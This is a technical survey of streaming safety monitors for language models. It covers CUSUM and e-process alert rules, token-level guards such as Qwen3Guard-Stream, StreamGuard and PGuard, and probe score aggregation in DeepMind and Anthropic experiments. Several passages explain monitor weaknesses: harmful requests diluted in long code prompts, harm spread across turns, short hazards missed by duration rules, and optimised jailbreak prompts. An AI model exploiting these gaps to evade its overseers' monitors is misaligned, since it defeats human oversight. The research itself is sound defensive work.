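Lorden's criterion sets a minimum average time to a false alarm, but an operator usually wants to limit the share of harmless responses that the monitor flags. An e-process can do this for responses of any length. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain an e-process as the wealth of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis, which here is that the text is harmless.

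The gambler starts with 1 unit and reinvests everything at each token. In the simplest version, each new score multiplies the gambler's wealth by its likelihood ratio. If 1% of harmless tokens and 30% of hazardous ones score high, a high score multiplies wealth by 30 and a low one by about 0.71. The bet is fair on harmless text because 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 0.71 ≈ 1, so expected wealth stays at 1 whenever the gambler stops.

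Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100. If this happened on more than 1% of harmless responses, the average payoff would exceed 1, which is impossible with fair bets. In general, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α on harmless output is at most α. This result, called Ville's inequality, lets the monitor check the wealth at every token without raising the false-alarm rate above α.

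The guarantee holds even when scores are not independent, as long as each bet is fair given everything that came before. In the earlier example of grouped scores, half of the high-scoring harmless tokens are followed by another high-scoring token. On entirely harmless text, this gambler's wealth would therefore grow about fifteenfold on average right after a high score. To keep the guarantee, the designer would have to use odds that reflect the grouping.

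An e-process can also be slow to flag a hazard that starts late. After 100 typical harmless tokens, the wealth in this example is around 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A hazard that began then would need nearly 50 tokens on average to raise the wealth to 100, compared with fewer than ten at the start of the response.

### What the reset to zero costs

CUSUM avoids this slowness with its floor. Shin and colleagues write the recursion with products instead of sums:

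Mₜ = (likelihood ratio at step t) × max(Mₜ₋₁, 1).

Whenever the gambler's wealth falls below 1, the maximum tops it up to 1 for free. The expected wealth on harmless text can then exceed 1, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. On an endless harmless text, the gambler is certain to eventually have a lucky streak big enough for CUSUM to raise a false alarm.

There is still a weaker guarantee, that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α. The refills add at most 1 unit of wealth per step, so the expected wealth at the alert cannot exceed the expected number of steps, and an alert requires a wealth of 1/α.

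With a threshold of 1,000, an e-process flags at most 0.1% of harmless responses, however long they are. On the independent normal scores used above, CUSUM with the same threshold raises a false alarm about every 6,400 tokens and flags roughly 14% of harmless 1,000-token responses.

An operator can restore a per-response limit on false alarms by fixing a maximum response length. CUSUM flags a harmless response of up to L tokens with probability at most αL, by the same argument about refills. To keep that probability to 1% at 1,000 tokens, the operator has to raise the threshold from 100 to 100,000, which adds about 14 tokens of delay for the weak hazard in the table.

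Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem on a real model in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*. Their monitor checks for reasoning that has gone wrong while a small reasoning model solves school mathematics problems. Its score aₜ runs from 0 to 1 and combines the model's uncertainty with word-for-word repetition. Each token multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(aₜ − μ₀), where λ sets the size of the bet and μ₀ is the highest average score expected for healthy text.

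They state that the plain product has Ville's guarantee only if the expected score of healthy text, given what came before, never exceeds μ₀, and that the version they deployed, which resets to zero, is not an e-process. They measured a false alarm rate of about 20% per solution, against a nominal limit of 5%. The reset and the dependence between scores may both contribute to the excess, but the experiment does not separate their effects. It covers only 100 problems, and they acknowledge that the calibration and test data need stricter separation.

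The choice of μ₀ mattered even more. In a first run, μ₀ was 0.15, below the average of 0.23 for healthy solutions, so the total rose on nearly every solution and the monitor flagged 93% to 95% of them. The researchers then raised μ₀ to 0.41, the 90th percentile of healthy scores. With this setting, on the compressed version of the model, 61% of alerts were correct and the monitor caught 46% of the bad solutions. Later experiments compare e-process monitors with a plain threshold.

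### How quickly a monitor can notice a hallucination

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies Lorden's formula to hallucinations, which are statements a model makes up. In the test set, 943 of the 2,700 replies contain a hallucination, and annotators marked the tokens involved. For each token, the monitor receives 33 measurements, such as the probability the writing model gave the token.

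Itkin estimates that a hallucinated token supplies about 3.5 units of evidence. With an average of one false alarm per 100 harmless tokens, the theoretical minimum delay is therefore ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Itkin advises treating this as an order of magnitude, because the estimate of the evidence assumes normal distributions and a second method gave a minimum of about 1.6 tokens. The true minimum is probably higher, because neighbouring measurements are correlated and each token therefore supplies less evidence than the formula assumes. The formula is also least exact when false alarms are this frequent.

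Real detectors were far slower. The delays below count only the onsets that each detector caught.

| Detector | Average delay | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Non-linear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a plain threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

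A recurrent network carries information forward from token to token, so Itkin regards both recurrent versions as a learned CUSUM. They took 11 to 13 tokens to detect an onset, against 31 for the linear baseline. But the fastest detector caught the fewest onsets, and a detector can seem fast because it catches only the easy ones. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the reply, the average delays rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens, so even a typical successful alert came around the time such a passage would end.

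Most of the improvement came from better scores. Itkin attributes about 13 of the 19 tokens between the slowest and fastest detectors to replacing the linear classifier with a non-linear one, and 4.5 to adding CUSUM. The remaining two are within the noise. A CUSUM that assumed normal distributions for the 33 measurements took about 41 tokens, longer than the linear classifier took without accumulation. Itkin cites earlier work by Snel and colleagues, who found that the first token of a hallucination is much easier to detect than those after it, which would leave little later evidence to add up.

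The false alarm rate in this experiment is too high for many uses. The replies averaged about 120 tokens, so if false alarms fell at random, a rate of one per 100 tokens would flag about 70% of harmless replies. Flagging only 1% of them would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens. That doubles the theoretical floor to 2.6 tokens and would presumably lower the share of onsets caught.

### CUSUM against a windowed mean

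Accumulation helped more in Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. Their monitor checks users' prompts, not a model's output, for text that a program has optimised to get past a model's refusals. Its score is the model's uncertainty about the next token, relative to the usual level on the operator's instructions. They compared CUSUM with a windowed method, which averages each token's improbability under the model over windows of 1 to 20 tokens and takes the highest average.

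The test used 1,012 adversarial and 1,012 harmless prompts on each of six models. The measure was F1, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of adversarial prompts caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. CUSUM scored 0.77 to 0.85 across the models, and the best window for each model scored 0.74 to 0.83. The two methods nearly tied on one model.

The two rules used different scores, so this comparison alone cannot show which rule is better. But on one model, Alshaalan and Rodrigues also ran CUSUM on the windows' score, and it reached 0.87, against 0.74 for the best window. A running total is much better suited to the adversarial text, which usually shifts the scores for a long stretch, than to a hallucination of 11 tokens.

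The published figures for that model imply that the original CUSUM flagged about a fifth of harmless prompts. Where adversarial prompts are rare, most of its alerts would be false. Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not claim their detector is optimal, because its score is not a likelihood ratio and tokens depend on one another. An adversary who adapts to a monitor can also limit the assurance that any such statistic provides.

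CUSUM also estimates where the change began, using the step after the total was last zero. On the same model, about 80% of the prompts CUSUM flagged were adversarial and triggered it only inside the optimised text, compared with 17% to 46% for the windows. The estimated onset can be too early. In the seven-score example, the total was last zero at step 1, so the estimate is step 2, where the spike was, although the moderately high stretch began at step 4.

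## Experiments on stopping a response while it is being written

A monitor that scores a response token by token can stop it before the reader has seen most of the harmful part. Since mid-2025, several research groups have built such monitors and tested them, mostly by replaying finished responses. Three of the monitors below use an explicit duration condition, either a count of harmful tokens or two in a row. Four others act on the first high score and are designed to make that score reliable enough on its own.

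### Counting harmful tokens

Li and colleagues call their count-based monitor the Streaming Content Monitor. Its rule, delay-k, stops a response after k harmful tokens. To train the monitor, they needed examples with a label on every token, so they created FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompts with responses. A language model marked each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, a grammatical rule then labeled every noun, verb and adjective as harmful, but not words such as prepositions.

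Li and colleagues also tried two other ways of labelling. One picked out tokens that a safety-trained model and an uncensored one gave very different probabilities. The other asked a language model to make the text harmless by deleting as few words as possible. Monitors trained on the grammatical labels classified whole responses best, with an F1 of 0.98, against 0.93 for deletion and 0.90 for model comparison. The labels are still crude, and they acknowledge that the labels may miss some nuances of harmful content.

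During training, a second scorer evaluates the complete response, and the monitor is penalized if its token scores contradict that evaluation. A token's score therefore partly reflects what the rest of the response seems likely to contain. In one example, a response about poaching begins with a few disapproving sentences, and the monitor responds to the word "However", which introduces the instructions.

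On held-out responses, raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision, the share of alerts that are correct, from about 0.84 to 0.98. Recall, the share of harmful responses caught, fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Given FineHarm's mix of harmful and harmless responses, these figures imply that the share of harmless responses flagged fell from about 15% to about 1.5%. If one response in 1,000 were harmful, the change would remove about 135,000 false alarms per million responses and add about 80 misses. About 15,000 false alarms would remain, alongside about 910 correct alerts.

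The miss rate rose so little because FineHarm's harmful responses contain a lot of harmful text. They average 416 words, and about a third of those words are labeled harmful. Most of these responses therefore contain far more than ten harmful words, unlike a response that leaks one password.

The monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, or very roughly 75 words. It caught about half of them within the first 10% of the text and more than 80% within the first 30%. These figures give the alert's position in the response, not the detection delay.

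FineHarm probably makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in use. Li and colleagues kept only responses whose sentence labels agreed with the label of the whole response. This filter kept 91% of the harmful responses they had collected but only 55% of the harmless ones. The harmless responses it removed were those in which the labelling model had marked a sentence as harmful, and they are the ones most likely to set off a monitor.

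Like any rule that counts from the start of a response, this one is also more likely to flag a harmless response the longer it is. Suppose one harmless token in 1,000 scores high, independently of the others, and k is 4. The rule then flags about 0.03% of harmless responses of 300 tokens, but 35% of those of 3,000 tokens. A run rule's false alarm rate would grow only about tenfold. FineHarm hardly tests this weakness, since its harmless responses average 216 words, about half the length of the harmful ones.

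*PGuard* retests the Streaming Content Monitor on other data. The monitor's F1 was 0.97 on FineHarm but averaged 0.78 over eight benchmarks. It also flagged 9% of the responses in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that the PGuard team treated as harmless. That is about four times the 2.3% of harmless responses it flagged in its developers' own test, though some of the WildChat responses may deserve a flag.

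### Two unsafe tokens in a row

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard classes each token as safe, controversial or unsafe. Controversial tokens count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode, so the mode sets the intensity threshold. The duration condition is a form of debouncing that requires two unsafe tokens in a row.

The training labels make such runs likely. To find where a training response turns unsafe, the Qwen team cut it off after each token and had several language models complete it. A token qualified if at least 85% of the completions were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text up to that token unsafe. The team then gave the first qualifying token and every later one the label of the whole response, whatever those later tokens contained.

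A guard trained on these labels learns to keep its score high once a hazard has begun. Harmless words inside a dangerous passage should therefore rarely interrupt a run of high scores, and waiting for a second token should add little more than one token of delay. But a mistaken high score may persist in the same way, and then waiting for a second token would filter out very few false alarms.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two tests of how soon its guard model flags unsafe content. In about 86% of 813 unsafe responses, the guard flagged its first token in the sentence that annotators had marked as the first unsafe one. The second test used 569 outputs that also included the model's reasoning before its answer. Such reasoning is less structured and harder to judge, and the guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. The team had removed examples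 on which its annotators disagreed, so both sets probably leave out the least clear-cut hazards.

Neither test measures the effect of debouncing. The team introduced it to prevent spurious flags but did not compare it with a rule that stops at the first unsafe token. The team's experiments on individual design choices tested the controversial label and the cleaning of the training data. It is therefore unknown how many false alarms the second-token requirement prevents, or how many short hazards it misses.

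Switching the largest guard between strict and loose mode changed its F1 by at most 1.5 points out of 100 on any benchmark of English responses, but by up to 10 points on users' prompts. The mode seems to matter much less for responses, perhaps because fewer of them fall into the controversial class.

The Qwen team also tested the guard in a system that holds back 40 tokens before display. On an alert, the system discards the unsafe text and has the model try again, up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of responses that a separate model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited for 70 extra tokens on average. With a buffer like this, the extra token that debouncing needs doesn't expose users to harmful text, so a designer could require a longer run.

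### Predicting harm before it appears

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, kept the two-in-a-row rule but changed what the score measures. Their monitor, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the response is likely to become, so an opening such as "To build a bomb, first you must" should score high even though it contains no instructions yet.

To produce the training score for a partial response, four language models each wrote four continuations of it. A guard model scored the 16 completed texts, and the average became the target. With this method, no one has to decide which token is the first unsafe one.

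The test of StreamGuard used the same 813 unsafe responses, with the end of the annotated sentence as the deadline. An alert at or before that point is on time, an alert after it is late, and a response with no alert is a miss. False alarms were measured on harmless responses from XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless items share many words with dangerous ones. The table shows Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode.

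| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| StreamGuard 1B | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard 3B | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

At the largest size, StreamGuard missed about 24 fewer of the 813 responses, with almost the same false alarm rate. At the middle size, it also missed fewer responses but raised more false alarms, so the comparison at that size does not show that prediction is better.

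The false alarm rates should be treated with some caution because two of them seem inconsistent. For Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, Kavumba and colleagues list 4.6% in strict mode and 5.4% in loose mode, but loose mode should flag only some of the responses that strict mode flags, so its rate should not be higher. StreamGuard's rate is no higher than either figure, so its advantage at that size does not depend on which one is right.

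The test measures timing less well than its categories suggest. In 91% of the responses, the annotated sentence is the first one, so a monitor rarely has to read a long harmless passage and then notice a change. Forecasting might help most in those cases, or cause the most premature alerts. An alert at the first token also counts as on time, so a monitor that fires too readily would show up only in the separate XSTest figures.

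A more informative experiment changed the training target but kept the two-in-a-row rule. The 8B monitor learned to predict either the highest or the lowest of the 16 harm scores instead of their average.

| Training target | On time | Late | Missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

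A monitor trained on the highest score alerts if even one of the 16 continuations turned out badly, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. The same duration condition can therefore be lenient with one scorer and strict with another. The models that write the continuations also affect the results. When Qwen2.5 7B wrote all of them, late alerts rose to 6.3% and misses to 7.8%.

### Scoring whole sentences

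*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger step, scoring the response only at the end of each sentence and stopping it at the first sentence where the score reaches the threshold. The reader sees each sentence only after the monitor has passed it. The model writes the next sentence during the check, so checking adds little waiting time. In a simulation with an average response of 160 tokens, the added delay was 36 milliseconds at ordinary writing speeds.

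Larger steps partly serve the same purpose as a duration condition. That average response has 16 sentence-sized pieces, so a single-score rule has 16 chances to raise a false alarm instead of 160. Each score is also based on a complete statement, which may clarify a word that looked alarming on its own. Because the monitor checks each sentence before anyone reads it, a hazard of a few words need not last for several steps to be caught.

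Across five benchmarks, SentGuard on average caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point, compared with about 70% and 9.3% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. However, SentGuard had slightly more false alarms than Qwen3Guard-Stream on XSTest and one other benchmark.

The scorer's training evidently mattered too, because sentence-sized steps were not enough by themselves. Yu and colleagues ran guards designed for complete responses at the same sentence boundaries. Three of these guards flagged between 45% and 59% of the safe responses on StreamSafe, the team's own benchmark of answers with visible reasoning.

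The SentGuard paper compares versions of the model trained with and without partial responses. On one benchmark, training with partial responses raised the share of hazards caught in the first sentence from 54% to 83%. The paper argues that this is more than a shift in the threshold because the gains persist in later sentences. But a lower threshold could also produce lasting gains, and the comparison does not include the false alarm rates needed to distinguish the two explanations.

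### Stopping at the first high token

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has no duration condition, even though it scores individual tokens. It stops the response as soon as one token's score exceeds the threshold. The method starts with a guard made for complete responses and applies a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activations into many simpler features. It then selects the features that differ most between safe and unsafe examples, typically 32, and uses their weighted sum as the score.

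On three response benchmarks, NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 84.3 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for the best of the other streaming monitors. But when *PGuard* retested it, NExT-Guard flagged 58% of the harmless XSTest responses. The PGuard team used a different underlying model and chose its own threshold because there was no official one. Even so, on the three benchmarks that both groups used, the retest results were only a few points below those that Fang and colleagues report for the same model. A good F1 on those benchmarks evidently does not rule out a very high false alarm rate on harmless text that resembles harmful text.

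Fang and colleagues also compared where different monitors stop a response. Annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses, chosen because the unsafe parts were easy to locate. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to intervene before that token, whereas NExT-Guard's alerts came closer to it. Fang and colleagues attribute the early alerts to isolated keywords. If so, requiring two consecutive flags did not prevent them. However, some early alerts may have been correct predictions, since these monitors learn to flag text that is likely to become unsafe.

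*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores risk with a small recurrent network attached to the model that writes the response. At each token, the network computes how much of its earlier evidence of risk to keep and how much to replace. The response stops as soon as one token's score exceeds the threshold, but that score also reflects the tokens before it.

They had labels only for whole responses, so they shaped the token scores through training. The training pushes the scores of the first ten tokens towards harmless and those of the last ten towards the response's true label. In between, it penalises scores that fluctuate or fall. This in effect builds the duration condition into the training, along with one of its weaknesses. A monitor trained to treat the first ten tokens as harmless is likely to miss a dangerous answer of a few words.

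Li, Wu and colleagues report that Kelp's average F1 is 15.61% higher than that of the best earlier method when any single token can trigger the alert. Their benchmark consists of responses that the protected models wrote, which is closer to real use than a fixed collection of texts. In tests by Fang and colleagues, however, Kelp averaged 73.2 on responses, slightly below the 75.7 of Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B.

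The same Alibaba group later built PGuard in versions with and without memory, so it offers the most direct evidence on the effect of memory. All versions flag a response as soon as a score reaches the threshold. One version scores each token using only the model's current activations. Another uses a recurrent network similar to Kelp's, and a third keeps several exponential moving averages of the activations over short and long timescales. The table shows the results with Qwen3-8B as the underlying model. "Look-alikes" are harmless responses to prompts that sound dangerous.

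| Version | Average F1 | Look-alikes flagged | Ordinary traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.815 | 7.10% | 2.80% |
| Recurrent network | 0.845 | 4.50% | 2.39% |
| Moving averages | 0.858 | 4.48% | 2.32% |

Memory both improved overall accuracy and reduced false alarms. The size of the gain depends on the model. With Qwen3.5-9B, the recurrent network did better than the moving averages.

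High scores also last longer when the monitor has memory. Among the responses that PGuard flagged on one benchmark, about 93% had at least 50 consecutive tokens above 0.5 when the monitor used moving averages, compared with 60% to 69% when it had no memory. Requiring a run of 50 tokens above 0.5 would therefore discard about 7% of the alerts from the version with moving averages and 31% to 40% of those from the version without memory. Requiring a run of only two or three would change almost nothing for the version with moving averages. The figures do not separate correct alerts from false ones, so they do not show whether the alerts with steady scores are correct.

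*PGuard* also reports that 86.3% of the unsafe responses it detected triggered an alert within the first 10% of the text. That figure excludes the unsafe responses it missed, and early alerts are easy to achieve when most harmful responses are harmful from the start.

### Separating the rule from the scorer

Comparisons between publications are weak evidence of which design is best, because the same monitor gets very different results in different publications. Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B's false alarm rate on XSTest responses is 0.76% in *PGuard*, 3.8% in the tests by Yu and colleagues and 4.6% in those by Kavumba and colleagues. Its F1 on SafeRLHF, another benchmark, is 64.6 in its developers' report and 93.0 in *PGuard*. These gaps are larger than most of the improvements that designers of new monitors report, so comparisons within one experiment are more reliable.

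The best of these experiments is by Li and colleagues, who applied the delay-k rule to their own Streaming Content Monitor and to four ordinary classifiers. The classifiers, trained only on complete responses, judged the unfinished text again after every token. The researchers chose the best intensity threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 and the best k from 1 to 10 for each system. The monitor did best with a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 and a k of 4. Three of the four classifiers did best with the strictest settings tested, a threshold of 0.9 and a k of 10.

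Even so, the largest classifier flagged 37% of harmless responses, while the Streaming Content Monitor of the same size flagged 2.3%. The classifier missed fewer harmful responses, 1.6% against 2.8%, but that hardly makes up for its extra false alarms. Changing the scorer cut false alarms by a factor of 16, even with a more lenient rule, whereas raising k from 1 to 10 with one scorer cut them by a factor of 10. A still larger k might have helped the classifiers, though their errors probably come in long groups.

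A duration condition therefore works best with a scorer that already handles partial text well and makes only scattered mistakes. It helps much less when the scorer is consistently wrong about a passage. StreamGuard's results are consistent with this, since changing its training targets under a fixed rule changed the miss rate by more than a factor of two.

It is still unclear whether a scorer with memory makes an explicit duration condition unnecessary. PGuard's published comparisons use the same single-score rule for every scorer, so they don't test the memoryless version with a rule that requires a run or a count of high scores. A fair test would add such a rule to the memoryless version, match the false alarm rates, and then compare misses and delay, with short hazards counted separately. Simple averaging of token scores, which probes often use, is an intermediate design because it adds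 memory without retraining the scorer.

An explicit rule is easier to adjust, whatever that test would show. An operator can quickly change k or the run length for each product, but changing how long a recurrent scorer retains information usually requires retraining it.

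## Experiments on averaging scores over a window of text

A probe usually gives each token its own score, so its designer has to choose how to combine a text's scores into one number to compare with the threshold. Google DeepMind and Anthropic published experiments on this choice in January 2026. Google DeepMind's probes score users' prompts, while Anthropic's probe scores a reply as the model generates it.

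### Four ways to combine token scores

The mean over the whole text gives every token equal weight, and the maximum uses only the highest-scoring token. The highest rolling mean, which is the highest average over any stretch of a fixed length, is a compromise. An exponential moving average does something similar without a fixed window. At each token it computes

Aₜ = αxₜ + (1 − α)Aₜ₋₁,

where xₜ is the new score and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The result for the text is the highest value that A reaches. A smaller α gives the average a longer memory. If scores are independent, an α of 0.5 smooths out noise about as well as a 3-token mean, and an α of 0.1 about as well as a 19-token mean.

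The next table shows these methods applied to four texts of 1,000 tokens each. Ordinary tokens score 0.1, except in the technical text, where every token scores 0.2.

| Text | Whole-text mean | Maximum | Highest ten-token mean | Highest moving average, α = 0.5 | Highest moving average, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with one spike of 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Harmless technical text | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
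| 20-token hazard scoring 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3-token hazard scoring 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The whole-text mean is higher for the harmless technical text than for either hazard, so any threshold low enough to catch a hazard would also flag that text. The maximum is highest for the harmless text with a spike. The ten-token mean clearly separates the 20-token hazard from both harmless texts, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss the 3-token hazard.

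The mean and the maximum both work less well as texts get longer. In a text of 900,000 tokens, a 200-token hazard that scores 0.9 raises the whole-text mean by less than 0.0002, far less than the ordinary difference between two harmless texts. Using the maximum amounts to a single-score rule, which raises more false alarms the longer the text is.

While a reply is being generated, the maximum, the moving average and the rolling mean can each raise an alert as soon as they reach the threshold, but averaging delays the alert. If scores jump from 0.1 to 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a 16-token rolling mean reaches it at the eighth hazardous token and a moving average with an α of 0.1 reaches it at the seventh. A hazardous passage with fewer tokens than that never raises either average to the threshold. The whole-text mean isn't available until the reply ends, and a running version of it responds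 more slowly as the reply grows.

Researchers still use the whole-text mean. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes it among three options, alongside the last token's score and a learned weighted average. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses it to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Its monitor averages token scores over the whole reasoning or answer and flags an average of 0.5 or more. If the tokens that reveal the behaviour scored 1 and all others scored 0.1, the revealing tokens would have to make up about 44% of the text to trigger a flag. This rule may suit behaviour that runs through an entire answer, but it could miss a single dangerous paragraph in a long one.

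### The origin of the highest rolling mean

Researchers had long used the maximum over short windows to classify text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) was apparently the first paper to apply the highest rolling mean to probe scores, using a window of 40 tokens. Its probes used the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice.

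The new method was not among the best in McKenzie and colleagues' tests, which used texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. The three best probes all used the whole text. One took the plain mean, another gave more weight to tokens with high scores, and the third, an attention probe, learned separately how much weight to give each token. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its context. The maximum and the highest rolling mean came close to the best probes only on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough to show whether a conversation was high-stakes.

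Weighting the whole text did not prevent false spikes, however. The attention probe classified as high-stakes a question about leaving through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery. Removing the word "emergency" changed the classification.

### Google DeepMind's tests on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues combined the rolling mean with an attention probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran all their probes on user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not on the model's outputs, so the tests don't measure how early a monitor would interrupt a reply.

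The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 short examples and chose the thresholds using short prompts. They then tested the probes on much longer prompts. The harmless ones were mostly computer code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request was a small part of a prompt that was otherwise code.

The table shows three pairs of probes. The probes in each pair share a training method and differ mainly in how they combine scores afterward.

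| Training | Combination of scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Whole-text mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear | Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | Whole-text weighted mean | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling attention | Highest ten-token weighted mean | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention | Maximum | 1.7% | 1.9% |

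The researchers chose the probe with the ten-token mean for their further experiments. Its results compare well with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which missed 6.1% of the long attacks and flagged 0.7% of the harmless prompts when asked to classify them.

Prompt length accounts for most of the difference between the two linear probes. The mean probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and the moving-average probe missed 11.4%, and both flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts. A threshold that worked for the mean probe on short prompts was far too high to catch an attack surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The moving-average probe still caught the attack, but it had many more chances to raise a false alarm.

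This moving average also reacted very quickly, because its α of 0.5 gave the newest token half of the total weight. The design follows *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. A slower average might have raised fewer false alarms, but Kramár and colleagues do not report testing one.

The attention probe's failure is more surprising, because the probe can learn to give harmless tokens very little weight, but these small weights add up over a long text. Suppose each of 20 harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they get 95% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only about 2% in a text of 900,000.

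Training on long prompts largely solved this problem. An attention probe trained on them missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. The probe still used a weighted mean of the whole text, so such a mean can work on long texts if the probe has learned from texts of that length. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, which is the main practical argument for the rolling window.

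The results do not fully isolate the effect of the rule, because the selected probe differs from the linear ones in more than its window. It passes each activation through a small neural network and has ten heads, each of which learns its own weights and scores. The "maximum" in the table is the sum of each head's highest score, rather than a single token's score.

In the pair trained with rolling windows, replacing the ten-token mean with the maximum after training changed the results very little. The published percentages fit a test of 231 long attacks and 812 long harmless prompts, which would mean the maximum had three fewer misses and five more false alarms. By contrast, the maximum did badly on a probe trained to use a whole-text average, so much of the window's benefit may come from training with it. However, the maximum's results varied widely between training runs, and on a similar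 probe with 20 heads it flagged 6.5% of the long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose the ten-token mean because it was more dependable, although the maximum had a slightly lower overall error.

The choice of threshold also explains much of the 44%. In a second analysis, which penalised misses less and so led to stricter thresholds, the attention probe with the maximum flagged 3.8% of the long harmless prompts and missed 2.2% of the long attacks. The moving average flagged 4.2% and missed 4.8%. The selected probe, with its original threshold, still raised fewer false alarms than either, but by a much smaller margin. The linear probe with the whole-text mean missed every long attack in this analysis.

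Averaging over ten tokens helps much less when the evidence is spread across a conversation. The selected probe missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose emerged over several messages. The linear probe with the moving average missed 5%, but it flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 11% for the selected probe. There were apparently only 61 of these harmless conversations, so the rates are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

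The window did not help when the test texts resembled the training texts. On public datasets about subjects such as ethics and the news, Kramár and colleagues measured how often a probe scored a random positive example above a random negative one. The median was 98.3% for an attention probe over the whole text and 97.9% for the rolling-window version.

### Anthropic's use of averaging in training

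The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads the prompt and the reply so far to look for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues average its scores over 16 tokens during training and use an exponential moving average when the probe is in use. They also changed which parts of a text matter most in training.

The change addresses a problem caused by labelling whole exchanges. Two replies may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would label the shared paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, pushing the probe towards a score of 50% for that paragraph.

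To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weight each position's training error according to how harmful the probe currently finds the text there. If z̄ₜ is the 16-token average at position t, the weight is

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ),

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. The setting τ, which was 1 in their experiments, determines how strongly the weights favour the most suspicious positions. The scores here are logits, which run from minus to plus infinity and equal zero at a probability of 50%. If an exchange had only three positions, with averages of −3, −3 and 2, the last would receive about 99% of the weight.

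The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. In a harmless exchange, a single stretch that the probe confidently mistakes for harmful receives nearly all the weight and leads to a large penalty. This matches how the monitor is used, since a single alert is enough to stop a reply.

The researchers tested both changes on about 7,000 exchanges from people whom Anthropic had asked to try to obtain dangerous information. They compared versions of the probe with neither change, only the averaging, only the weighting, and both. For each version, they set the threshold so that the probe blocked 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Each change alone reduced the number of harmful replies that got through, and the version with both did best, letting about 1.4% of the attempts succeed.

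Every version had the same refusal rate, so the improvement cannot come only from a lower threshold. This makes the comparison cleaner than the Gemini one, in which misses and false alarms changed together. However, the refusal rate was matched only on WildChat's general mix of conversations. On harmless scientific requests, the probe raised more alerts than separate classifiers with the same refusal rate on WildChat.

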